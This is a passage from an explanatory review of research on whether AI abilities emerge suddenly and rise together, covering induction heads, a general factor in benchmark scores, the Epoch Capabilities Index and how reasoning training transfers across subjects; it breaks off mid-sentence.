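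Thresholds that nearly coincide in loss can also be far apart in compute. Suppose that no model could get the loss below 1.7 and that the rest of the loss falls as compute to the power of −0.1. If one ability appears at a loss of 2.25 and another at 2.15, the second needs

(0.55 / 0.45)¹⁰ ≈ 7.4 times as much compute

The two abilities would seem to appear at almost the same time on a graph of ability against loss, but a developer who triples training compute every year would get the second nearly two years after the first.

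A test's format, as well as its subject, may create a common threshold. MMLU requires a model to answer with one of the offered letters, so a model that can't do this will fail in law, medicine and history, however much it has learned about them. Once it can, it may seem to improve in all 57 subjects together. In that case, one missing skill would have held back every score, but it would be a rather trivial skill. The format doesn't fully explain Du and colleagues' results, though, because scores on reading tests with a similar format improved from the start. They think MMLU requires harder and more varied knowledge.

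### One training run is not enough

Researchers usually train only one model of each size because large models are expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small Transformers hundreds of times each, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

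At many sizes, some models had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not, with few in between. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success. A researcher with only one model of each size would probably see a sudden jump. The two groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring did not create them.

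There was also a real minimum size. Models with one layer never learned to handle the longer numbers, even when Zhao and colleagues made them wider, but some three-layer models handled them very well. This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Both sides in the dispute were partly right about this task, because it did have a threshold, but the jump in a typical series of models would appear at a different size.

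To test something closer to an ordinary language model, Zhao and colleagues took a pre-trained model with 500 million parameters, replaced its last layer with random weights, and trained it further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 5 per cent of the mixture was MMLU, most of the models couldn't give a valid answer. At 10 per cent, the models split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other scoring at least 25 per cent, which is the score expected from random guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 could give valid answers. A model three times the size did so reliably at 10 per cent. The experiment shows how a model can suddenly learn the form of a test, but it doesn't explain how the model acquires the knowledge the test is meant to measure.

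These results also make it harder to tell whether abilities appear together. Suppose two skills each have an even chance of appearing at a certain model size, independently of each other. A quarter of training runs will produce both skills, a quarter will produce neither, and half will produce exactly one. Someone who trains a single model might wrongly conclude that the skills depend on each other, or that one is much harder.

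### Looking for sudden changes in small models

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for an abrupt change in a 3.6-million-parameter model as it learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They report that at one point in training the model switched from fragments to coherent words, with no sign of this in its loss. But a six-letter word is correct only if all six letters are right, so counting correct words, like exact-match scoring, can make gradual improvement look abrupt. One model trained on one small collection of text is also weak evidence that language models in general change this way.

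If thresholds come from gradual changes, researchers should be able to predict at least some of them. A 100-question test can't distinguish a model that is right once in 10,000 attempts from one that is never right, so Hu and colleagues (2023) proposed collecting a great many answers from small models to measure their tiny success rates. Snell and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), gave small models extra training on the task itself, which made the ability appear earlier. From the size of this shift, they could in some cases predict when models without the extra training would gain the ability, using models with as little as a quarter of the compute needed to reach that point. This is useful, but the range is short compared with the gap between the largest GPT-3 model and the next largest, which used one-fourteenth of the compute.

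The dispute is now partly about the word "emergence". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites a list of 137 abilities that earlier researchers had called emergent. Krakauer and colleagues do not accept a sudden rise in scores as sufficient evidence of emergence. They note that in physics a property can be emergent without appearing abruptly, so long as it permits a simpler description of the whole system, as when pressure and density replace the positions of countless molecules. They want evidence that a language model has formed a new internal representation that allows a similar simplification. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, agrees that arguments about scoring and loss thresholds miss the point, but he thinks neural networks do have genuinely emergent abilities, because these arise from the interaction of many simple parts. We cannot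 infer from either definition whether abilities will arrive together. But Krakauer and colleagues are right that we can learn more by looking inside a model than from its scores, especially if several abilities depend on the same internal change.

### How an induction head works

The best-studied candidate for such a change is the induction head. A head is one of several attention operations that a Transformer runs in parallel in each layer. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next again.

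Suppose a news story begins with the name "Zelda Okafor" and later repeats "Zelda." The model uses two heads in different layers to predict the next word.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head looks back one place from every word. At the first "Okafor", it adds a note that the word before was "Zelda".
2. When the model reaches the second "Zelda", an induction head in a later layer searches for a word with the note "the word before was Zelda". In terms of attention, the query at the second "Zelda" matches the key at "Okafor".
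3. The induction head copies "Okafor" from there and raises its probability as the next word.

This name doesn't need to have appeared in the training data. The same two heads would work for a street name, a line of code or a string of random symbols, so the algorithm is general in a limited sense. It normally needs at least two layers, because the second head uses the first head's output.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, examined how these heads develop in 34 Transformers, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. The researchers measured in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to do better without changing its weights, by comparing each model's loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. A model that uses context well should predict the later token more accurately.

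In every model with more than one layer, this measure improved sharply early in training, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same short period, and the otherwise smooth overall loss curve had a small bump. Models with only one layer formed no induction heads and did not show this sharp improvement.

This timing is only a correlation, since something else could have caused both changes. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that each key could include some information from the previous token, which the first head normally supplies. One-layer models could then form induction heads, and their in-context learning improved. In deeper models, both changes came earlier in training. The researchers also switched off individual heads in small trained models, and in-context learning worsened most when they removed induction heads.

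The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is strong for small models with only attention layers, and somewhat weaker for small models that also have the other processing layers of a normal Transformer. For large models, the evidence is only correlational, because Olsson and colleagues did not switch off heads in them.

### Is this one change that serves many tasks?

The evidence that induction heads support a broad range of abilities is fairly good. Copying a repeated phrase is useful in almost any kind of text. In larger models, Olsson and colleagues also found induction heads that matched words to their translations in another language, and others that recognised an abstract pattern in a list of made-up examples. A single head could do both, as well as literal copying. But it is hard to know how much of a large model's skill at these tasks came from such heads.

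An induction head needs information from a previous-token head, and *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh et al., 2024) found that three smaller parts had to develop before the whole mechanism worked. This resembles a missing gear, since the last part to develop makes the others much more useful. Ordinary training produced the mechanism in every model with enough layers, without anyone having to invent it. The change to the keys helped deeper models learn it earlier, but they would have learned it anyway. This gives some support to Christiano's view that developers, unlike natural selection, will not leave simple and useful improvements unused for long.

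Induction heads probably form too early in training to explain the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list. All the GPT-3 models trained on 300 billion tokens. If they followed the same pattern as Anthropic's models, even the smallest would have formed induction heads in the first 2 per cent of its training. Yet the smaller GPT-3 models still failed at arithmetic and MMLU at the end of training. Induction heads may be necessary for such tasks, but they can't be sufficient.

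Model size also made surprisingly little difference to Olsson and colleagues' measure, the gap between how well a model predicts the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. After the early jump, this gap was about the same in small and large models. Larger models predicted both tokens better, but did not gain more from the text in between. This seems to conflict with an argument, mentioned by Krakauer and colleagues, that large models' emergent abilities come mostly from better in-context learning, but the two claims use different measures. A model may become much better at working out a new task from a few examples without any change in the gap between the two tokens.

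Later experiments have tested the heads on tasks of this second kind. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) switched off the strongest induction heads, a small share of all heads, in two models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. The models were then close to guessing on some abstract patterns, and they gained little from seeing examples on ordinary language tasks. This extended the causal evidence to much larger models than Olsson and colleagues could test this way.

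In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found instead that learning from a few examples depended mainly on function vector heads rather than induction heads, especially in the larger models. Function vector heads form a compact representation of the task the examples share, such as "give the opposite of this word". Some heads do both jobs, so switching off induction heads can also remove function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt separated the two across 12 models.

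They also found that many function vector heads had started out as induction heads. Simple copying may therefore be a step towards a more flexible ability that develops later. If so, the early change mattered for many tasks, but some of its effects came later in training. Researchers would date the gain to the first few billion tokens if they measured only how well models predict repeated text, but later if they tested new tasks, which might also lead them to credit a different mechanism.

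### Many small skills behind a smooth curve

Induction heads are unusual because the overall loss changes visibly when they form. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest that a language model learns a vast number of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that most are far too minor to affect the loss visibly. They propose that a model either has a given skill or does not, and that it learns the most frequently useful skills first.

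Suppose we rank the skills by how often they help to predict a word, and that the usefulness of skill number k is proportional to

1 / k^(1 + α)

When a model has learned the first n skills, the loss that remains comes from all the skills it still lacks. Adding these up gives a total that is roughly proportional to

1 / n^α

This curve is smooth, even though the model learns each skill all at once. It also has the same form as observed scaling laws if the number of skills a model can learn is proportional to its size. With an α of 0.1, halving the remaining loss takes about 1,000 times as many skills. Skill number one million is then about 2,000 times less useful than skill number 1,000, so nobody looking at the overall loss would notice when a model learned it.

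Michaud and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem made of many separate subtasks, some much more common than others. Networks learned each subtask abruptly and at a different time, while the average loss followed a smooth curve. They then studied real language models by grouping predictions that rely on similar changes to the weights. Some groups were easy to recognise, such as continuing a numbered sequence. But the groups depend partly on the grouping method, and predictions in real text often improved gradually or in several stages, perhaps because they draw on more than one skill. Schaeffer and colleagues thought the hypothesis was very interesting but needed more study.

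If Michaud and colleagues are right, abilities should normally arrive at widely different scales, unless the last skill they require is the same. Suppose that translating a recipe requires skills 200, 5,000 and 90,000, and that summarising a contract requires skills 700, 12,000 and 90,000. A model will become able to do both of these seemingly unrelated tasks when it learns skill 90,000. A third task that requires skill 400,000 will need a model more than four times as large. A single minor skill could therefore complete several abilities at once, even though the model had been steadily learning thousands of others.

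The same idea could reconcile Du and colleagues' shared threshold with the wide spread in Wei and colleagues' list. Exam questions and maths problems may both depend on a skill that models learn at a loss of about 2.2, while Word in Context depends on a rarer one. Nobody has identified such a shared skill or shown that removing it from a trained model makes both abilities disappear. Without that evidence, the two abilities could also depend on unrelated skills that happen to be about equally hard to learn.

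## Whether AI abilities rise together

Comparing the test scores of many models is another way to look for something that different abilities share. If the models that are best at law are usually also best at chemistry and programming, the models may differ mainly in a general factor, a single dimension like the one psychologists find in people's test scores. This factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in people's scores, and the share is often higher in language models.

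### How to extract a general factor

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. The scores here are invented.

| Model | Released | Maths | Law | Coding | Score on the first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 20 | 40 | 20 | −1.8 |
| B | 2024 | 40 | 20 | 40 | −1.3 |
| C | 2026 | 60 | 80 | 80 | +1.8 |
| D | 2026 | 80 | 60 | 60 | +1.3 |

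The first step is to put the tests on the same scale, by subtracting each test's average (50) and dividing by its standard deviation (22.4). The correlations are then 0.6 between maths and law, and 0.8 between coding and each of the others. The last step is to find the weighted sum of the three rescaled scores that varies most from one model to another:

0.56 × maths + 0.56 × law + 0.61 × coding

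This sum is the first principal component. It accounts for 82 per cent of the variation in the table, but would account for only 33 per cent if the three tests were unrelated. Factor analysis, a closely related method, counts only the variation that tests share, so percentages from the two methods aren't strictly comparable.

The general factor in these four models comes entirely from the newer models, which score higher on average on every test. The two models from 2024 average 30 on each test, and the two from 2026 average 70. If we subtract each year's average, the correlation between maths and law falls from 0.6 to −1, and the other two correlations fall to zero. The correlation of −1 means that, of the two models from each year, the one that is better at maths is worse at law.

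### How strong is the factor?

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, examined 591 models and 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and knowledge. They started with 3,862 models but removed most, mainly because they were near copies of others. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. They suggest that the models' scores contain less noise, because many of the tests have hundreds of questions and models don't get tired. But the tests were fairly narrow. None measured spatial ability, and two were high-school history tests, one European and one American, whose scores correlated at 0.97.

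*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that the first three principal components accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation in test scores among 77 pre-trained models. The first was roughly an average of all the tests, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

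Several researchers have since repeated the exercise with other models and tests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, did so in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) used a public leaderboard of open models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used published scores for well-known models. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) both used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

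| Study | Models | Tests | Variation due to the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | up to 39, created in 2023 or later | about half |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variation |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |

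The highest figure comes from the fewest tests and the lowest from the most varied collection, so the size of the factor probably depends a good deal on which tests researchers include. Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found three factors in language models with another that found one, and attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests.

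*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures for AI abilities, using data from more than 4,000 models. The structure that best predicted held-out answers had one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Its average error was 0.21, compared with 0.23 for a general factor alone and 0.22 for separate factors alone. The differences are small, but they suggest that neither a general factor nor separate factors alone describe the models fully.

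### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turns this common dimension into a published score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* describes it as a combination of nearly 40 benchmarks, and the institute has added more since. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which determine the score that a model should get:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ECI − difficulty)))

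For example, if a test has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ECI of 130 should score 27 per cent and a model with an ECI of 150 should score 73 per cent. With a slope of 0.3, the same two models should score 5 and 95 per cent. Scores on a steep test therefore rise from near zero to near 100 per cent over a small range of ECI, even if general capability is rising steadily.

Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each test from the results of models that took several of the same tests. This allows an early model to be compared with a recent one even if they have no test in common, as long as other models' results connect the tests they took. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150.

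The index relies on different benchmarks ranking models in a similar order, and they mostly do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

But two models can have the same ECI and very different strengths, and a highly specialised model may get a low score despite excelling in its own field. Differences between scores are also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A straight line on a graph of the ECI therefore doesn't show that ability is growing at a constant rate.

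Abilities that share a common factor can rise together and still reach a given level years apart. If the best model's score rises by 10 ECI points a year, the best model will reach 50 per cent on a test of difficulty 130 three years before it does on a test of difficulty 160, even if all models rank in the same order on both tests.

### Does a common factor have a common cause?

A general factor could appear even if there were no general ability. Krakauer describes an explanation of human test scores that dates back to the psychologist Godfrey Thomson in 1916. Suppose a mind has 100 unrelated skills, all equally important, and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Two tests will share 36 skills on average, so the correlation between them will be about 36/60, or 0.6. With 12 such tests, a single factor would account for about 60 per cent of the variation, not far below the 66 per cent that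 Ilić and Gignac found. This is close to the toolbox picture of the mind, in which different tasks need several of the same tools. The factor would still summarise the scores, but there would be no single ability for an algorithm to improve.

Epoch AI similarly distinguishes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, every ability takes separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

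The contingent world resembles the many-separate-parts account, with developers spending enough to improve every field together. Their heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries fits this fairly well, but it would also make sense in a deep world if practice in one industry helped in others.

To narrow the possible explanations, Krakauer removed the trend over time from each test's scores. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations remained positive. Zhu did the same with a larger and newer set of models. With three factors extracted, the main factor's share of common variation fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. He had decided beforehand that a fall of at least 15 points would confirm that release date was important, and this fall was a tenth of a point too small. A substantial part of the real factor remains when release date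 is held fixed, unlike the invented factor in the table of four models.

The evidence on model size is similar. When Kearns removed the effect of the number of parameters from scores on 19 reasoning tasks, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He concluded that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for scale. When he included size in his statistical model and allowed for scores levelling off near the top and bottom of a test, the factor that had accounted for 72 per cent of shared variation split into three that accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

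However, he found nearly the same split, with shares of 41, 37 and 14 per cent, when he adjusted only for the levelling off, not for size. So the split isn't evidence that size created the factor. The fall in the average correlation is better evidence, and it suggests that size explains some of the pattern but not most of it.

Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of training compute, because models of the same size may be trained on very different amounts of text. Ruan and colleagues found that, within families of models that share a training recipe, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best models' scores on the first component rose clearly with compute, while their scores on the second and third hardly changed. Compute is therefore a strong candidate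 for a shared cause. Zhu found that compute explained little more after he removed the effect of release date, but newer models also tend to use more compute, so the two effects are hard to separate.

These adjustments may remove a real effect. If more compute improves a model's general ability, subtracting the effect of compute also subtracts that improvement. Zhu makes the same point about release date, since newer models contain real improvements in data and algorithms. Any correlation that remains after the adjustment must have another source, but one that disappears may have come from either a coincidence of timing or the mechanism researchers are looking for.

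Shared training data is another possible cause. Most language models are trained on overlapping collections of internet text, and Krakauer says this overlap could produce correlations between abilities without a shared mechanism. But text used to train every model can't by itself explain why some models do better than others. For training data to explain the correlations, it must also differ between models, for instance because one developer has more and cleaner text on law, medicine and programming alike.

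Hardy and colleagues found some indirect evidence that developers' choices matter. The identity of a model's submitter accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation that affected leaderboard rankings, more than the model's architecture did. This measure is rough because it combines differences in training methods, documentation and much else. They also point out that many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few original models, so 4,000 entries provide much less independent evidence than 4,000 separately trained models would.

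Zhu used a different test, predicting each benchmark from the others. Three factors predicted the results slightly better than one with simple linear methods, but not with methods based on decision trees. The four benchmarks that measured paid professional work or tasks with many steps did not form a separate factor.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual skill that none of them has been trained on, and checking whether their scores follow general capability. The scores should do so in a deep world but might not in a contingent one. This test would be difficult to arrange because outsiders don't know what is in the training data. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, so general capability may seem to carry over less often than it does.

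### Where abilities come apart

Epoch AI also found a weaker second component. Models scored high on it if they were relatively good at operating computers and carrying out long office tasks, and relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, while GPT-5 scored lowest. The component was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's focus on programming, computer use and office tasks. Gains in those areas apparently did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

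Krakauer thinks the general factor has weakened as models have become more specialised. On four tests, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64 per cent among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. But the later group contained only four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a change.

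He also found that after removing the general factor, seven of the ten correlations among five tests became negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this is a result of arithmetic, so it is weak evidence that models sacrifice some abilities for others. When a factor weights five tests almost equally, removing it leaves each model with scores that sum to nearly zero, so a model above zero on one test has to be below zero on others. If the remaining variation is similar on each test, the average correlation must be about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and simple word problems with programming.

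Results from 2026 show how much one model's abilities can differ. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. We can't compare the two percentages directly, but we can compare each with human performance. Very few people could solve the mathematics problems, whereas human testers solved every ARC-AGI-3 environment.

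The gaps have also closed at different times. When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best score was 0.50 per cent. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent on it but 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the foundation's original puzzle test. Astra reached 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in September. If skill at new puzzles is treated as a single ability, the date it arrived depends heavily on which of the two tests is used.

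Astra's score also depended on its harness, the software that passes the puzzle to the model and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models. With a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working text, it scored 99.9 per cent without any new training. Much of the apparent weakness may therefore have been in how the system kept track of what it had already seen, which is a more specific fault than a general lack of reasoning.

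### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we should expect such unevenness. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and call it more general if it works for a wider range of goals and environments. There are vastly many possible goals and environments, and no natural way to decide how much each should count. One set of weights could give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another equally reasonable set would give a very different answer.

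They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI combines superhuman strengths with mistakes that few people would make. A person who scores well on an IQ test can usually do many other things well, but a machine with the same score may not have those other abilities. They also argue that mistaking a strawberry for a poodle doesn't show that an image classifier is unintelligent, just as being fooled by an optical illusion doesn't show that a person is. They expect AI to surpass people in many fields without its abilities ever resembling ours.

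A defender of the general factor can accept most of this, because the factor ranks models against one another and doesn't require their strengths to match those of people. We could rank pocket calculators from worst to best on every kind of sum, even though none of them can recognise a face. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated, but scores on AI benchmarks are strongly correlated. A few dimensions can also be useful for prediction. Ruan and colleagues used them, with results from weaker models, to predict how well GPT-4 would perform on tasks involving many actions.

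Chilson and Schwitzgebel could answer that benchmarks are a small and unrepresentative sample of possible tasks, chosen mostly because people value them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* similarly suggests that many current benchmarks measure the same thing. This reply limits how far the factor extends but doesn't explain it away, because law, programming and science are different enough that their correlation is informative. The defender's claim is stronger for the kinds of task already in the benchmarks than for tasks nobody targeted, which matter most in judging whether a gain is general.

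## What reasoning training changed, and how broadly

Researchers can train a model on one kind of problem and test it on different kinds to see whether improving one ability improves the others, which correlations between test scores can't show. They have done this often since late 2024, when developers began to train language models to reason at length before answering.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first well-known reasoning model, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025. Both relied on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for outputs that a computer can verify, such as a correct number or a program that passes its tests. This is an algorithmic change because it alters the training objective and recipe.

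### How a model learns from checked answers

DeepSeek first tried the method on a pre-trained model without showing it any worked examples, and called the result R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training, which repeats four steps.

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each starting with some reasoning.
2. A program checks the final answers and rewards the right ones.
3. The training procedure compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the other 15.
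4. It adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the better answers and less likely to write the worse ones, with limits on how far one adjustment can go.

The comparison in the third step uses the formula

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, they get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries has a 15 per cent chance of at least one right answer among 16. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 tries, the chance is 0.16 per cent.

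The program doesn't score the reasoning, so the model can reason in any way and, up to a limit, at any length. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and it checked its work and tried other approaches more often. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition for school pupils, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Some of that gain depended on length. Its scores and the length of its answers both jumped after step 8,200 of 10,400, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer.

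Reasoning training helped R1 itself with several academic subjects but did not make it better at everything. DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then tested it before and after the first round of reinforcement learning. This comparison is close to an ablation. The AIME score rose from 59.0 to 74.0 per cent, a programming score from 57.5 to 63.5, and a score on hard exam questions in many subjects from 74.1 to 83.8. But the score on a test of how well people would like its answers to general requests fell from 77.0 to 73.2, and reached 92.3 only after DeepSeek added non-reasoning data and rewards for helpfulness.

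### Training on one subject and testing on others

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 published reasoning models. Most had improved at mathematics, but the gains did not transfer to other fields. Gains transferred better in models trained by reinforcement learning than in models trained to imitate worked solutions.

The published models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems, using imitation for one and reinforcement learning for the other. Imitation improved the model's science and planning scores but lowered its score for following instructions from 69.2 to 42.3 per cent. Reinforcement learning raised its scores on all 12 tests, eight of which had nothing to do with mathematics. The gains on those eight are good evidence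 of breadth, because the extra training covered only mathematics.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same mathematics problems. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost.

| Test | Qwen, 2025 experiment | Qwen, 2026 experiment | Gemma, 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | +42.7 | +18.8 | +2.5 |
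| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| Medical exams (HeadQA) | +2.6 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | +18.2 | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | +6.3 | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |

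Qwen improved in most fields in both experiments, though by very different amounts. Gemma improved little in mathematics and got slightly worse in almost every other field. The same training can therefore have broad benefits in one model and narrow benefits in another. A small gain in mathematics leaves less improvement to carry over to other fields, but that doesn't explain why Gemma got worse at science and planning.

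The planning scores also show how much a measured gain can depend on testing the original model fairly. Before training, Qwen scored 10.7 per cent in one team's experiment and 54.3 per cent in the other's. After training, it scored 65.4 and 66.1 per cent. The scores after training are close, but the first team's gain is nearly five times as large as the second's. A pre-trained model may find the right answer but fail to write it in the format the scoring program expects. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that its untrained model scored only 13 per cent on a standard mathematics test largely for this reason.

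In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared four subjects by training Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time. The logic problems were about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and the puzzles covered 36 other types. The table shows gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
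| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics did little for logic. Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that pre-training had included a great deal of mathematics and much less logic of this kind, so almost any reasoning practice helped the model use the mathematics it had already learned.

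The gains in science are weaker evidence than they look. Each question on that test has four options, so guessing should score 25 per cent, but the models began at between 8 and 11 per cent. After training on mathematics or logic they scored about 20 and 22 per cent, still worse than guessing. They may have learned little more than to choose one of the options.

Training a model on one subject can also lower its score on a subject it learned earlier. The model trained on science scored 38.3 per cent on the science test, but only 25.4 per cent after further training on mathematics. A model trained on mathematics first and science second scored 40.8 per cent on the same test.

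In an earlier experiment with larger models, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found a similar split between subjects. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, they trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from each of six fields. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other fields. They improved much less at logic, reading tables and predicting what a program would do unless the training included those tasks. Even within mathematics and programming, training in other fields raised scores less on the hardest tests than on easier ones.

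Cheng, Hao and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a much larger mixture of all six fields. It scored 39.4 per cent on a type of logic-grid puzzle, while three models of the same size that other groups had trained mainly on mathematics and science each scored 1 per cent or less. If reasoning training improved one general ability that all these tasks relied on equally, the gap should have been much smaller.

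The training problems may not need answers that a program can check. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Most of the mathematical skill was therefore probably there already. The gains spread less well in the other direction, as rewards from a program that checked answers improved open-ended writing only up to a point.

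Researchers disagree about which subject, when trained on, most improves performance in the others. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that training on mathematics helped in every other field it examined, while training in those fields did little or nothing for mathematics. This is roughly the opposite of what Yang, Wang and colleagues found. The difference may be partly because the 2026 paper calculated guaranteed minimum scores rather than actual ones.

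The most impressive transfer was from puzzles to mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) further trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The share of hard olympiad problems it could solve when allowed many attempts rose from 16 to 36 per cent. The model had already seen mathematics earlier in its training, but it seems to have learned from the puzzles ways of using that mathematics, such as proposing a hypothesis and abandoning it when it fails.

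*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) draws a similar distinction between choosing a strategy and carrying it out. It compared two models trained on different sets of artificial tasks. One became better at seeing the structure of a problem and scored higher on five harder mathematics tests, while the other became better at long mechanical calculations and scored higher on an easier test. These results fit the toolbox picture of the mind, in that skill at choosing a strategy carried over between fields more readily than skill at carrying it out, which still needed practice in the field itself.

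### New abilities or better use of old ones?

If reasoning training mostly brings out what a model can already do, pre-training deserves much of the credit for the gains. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

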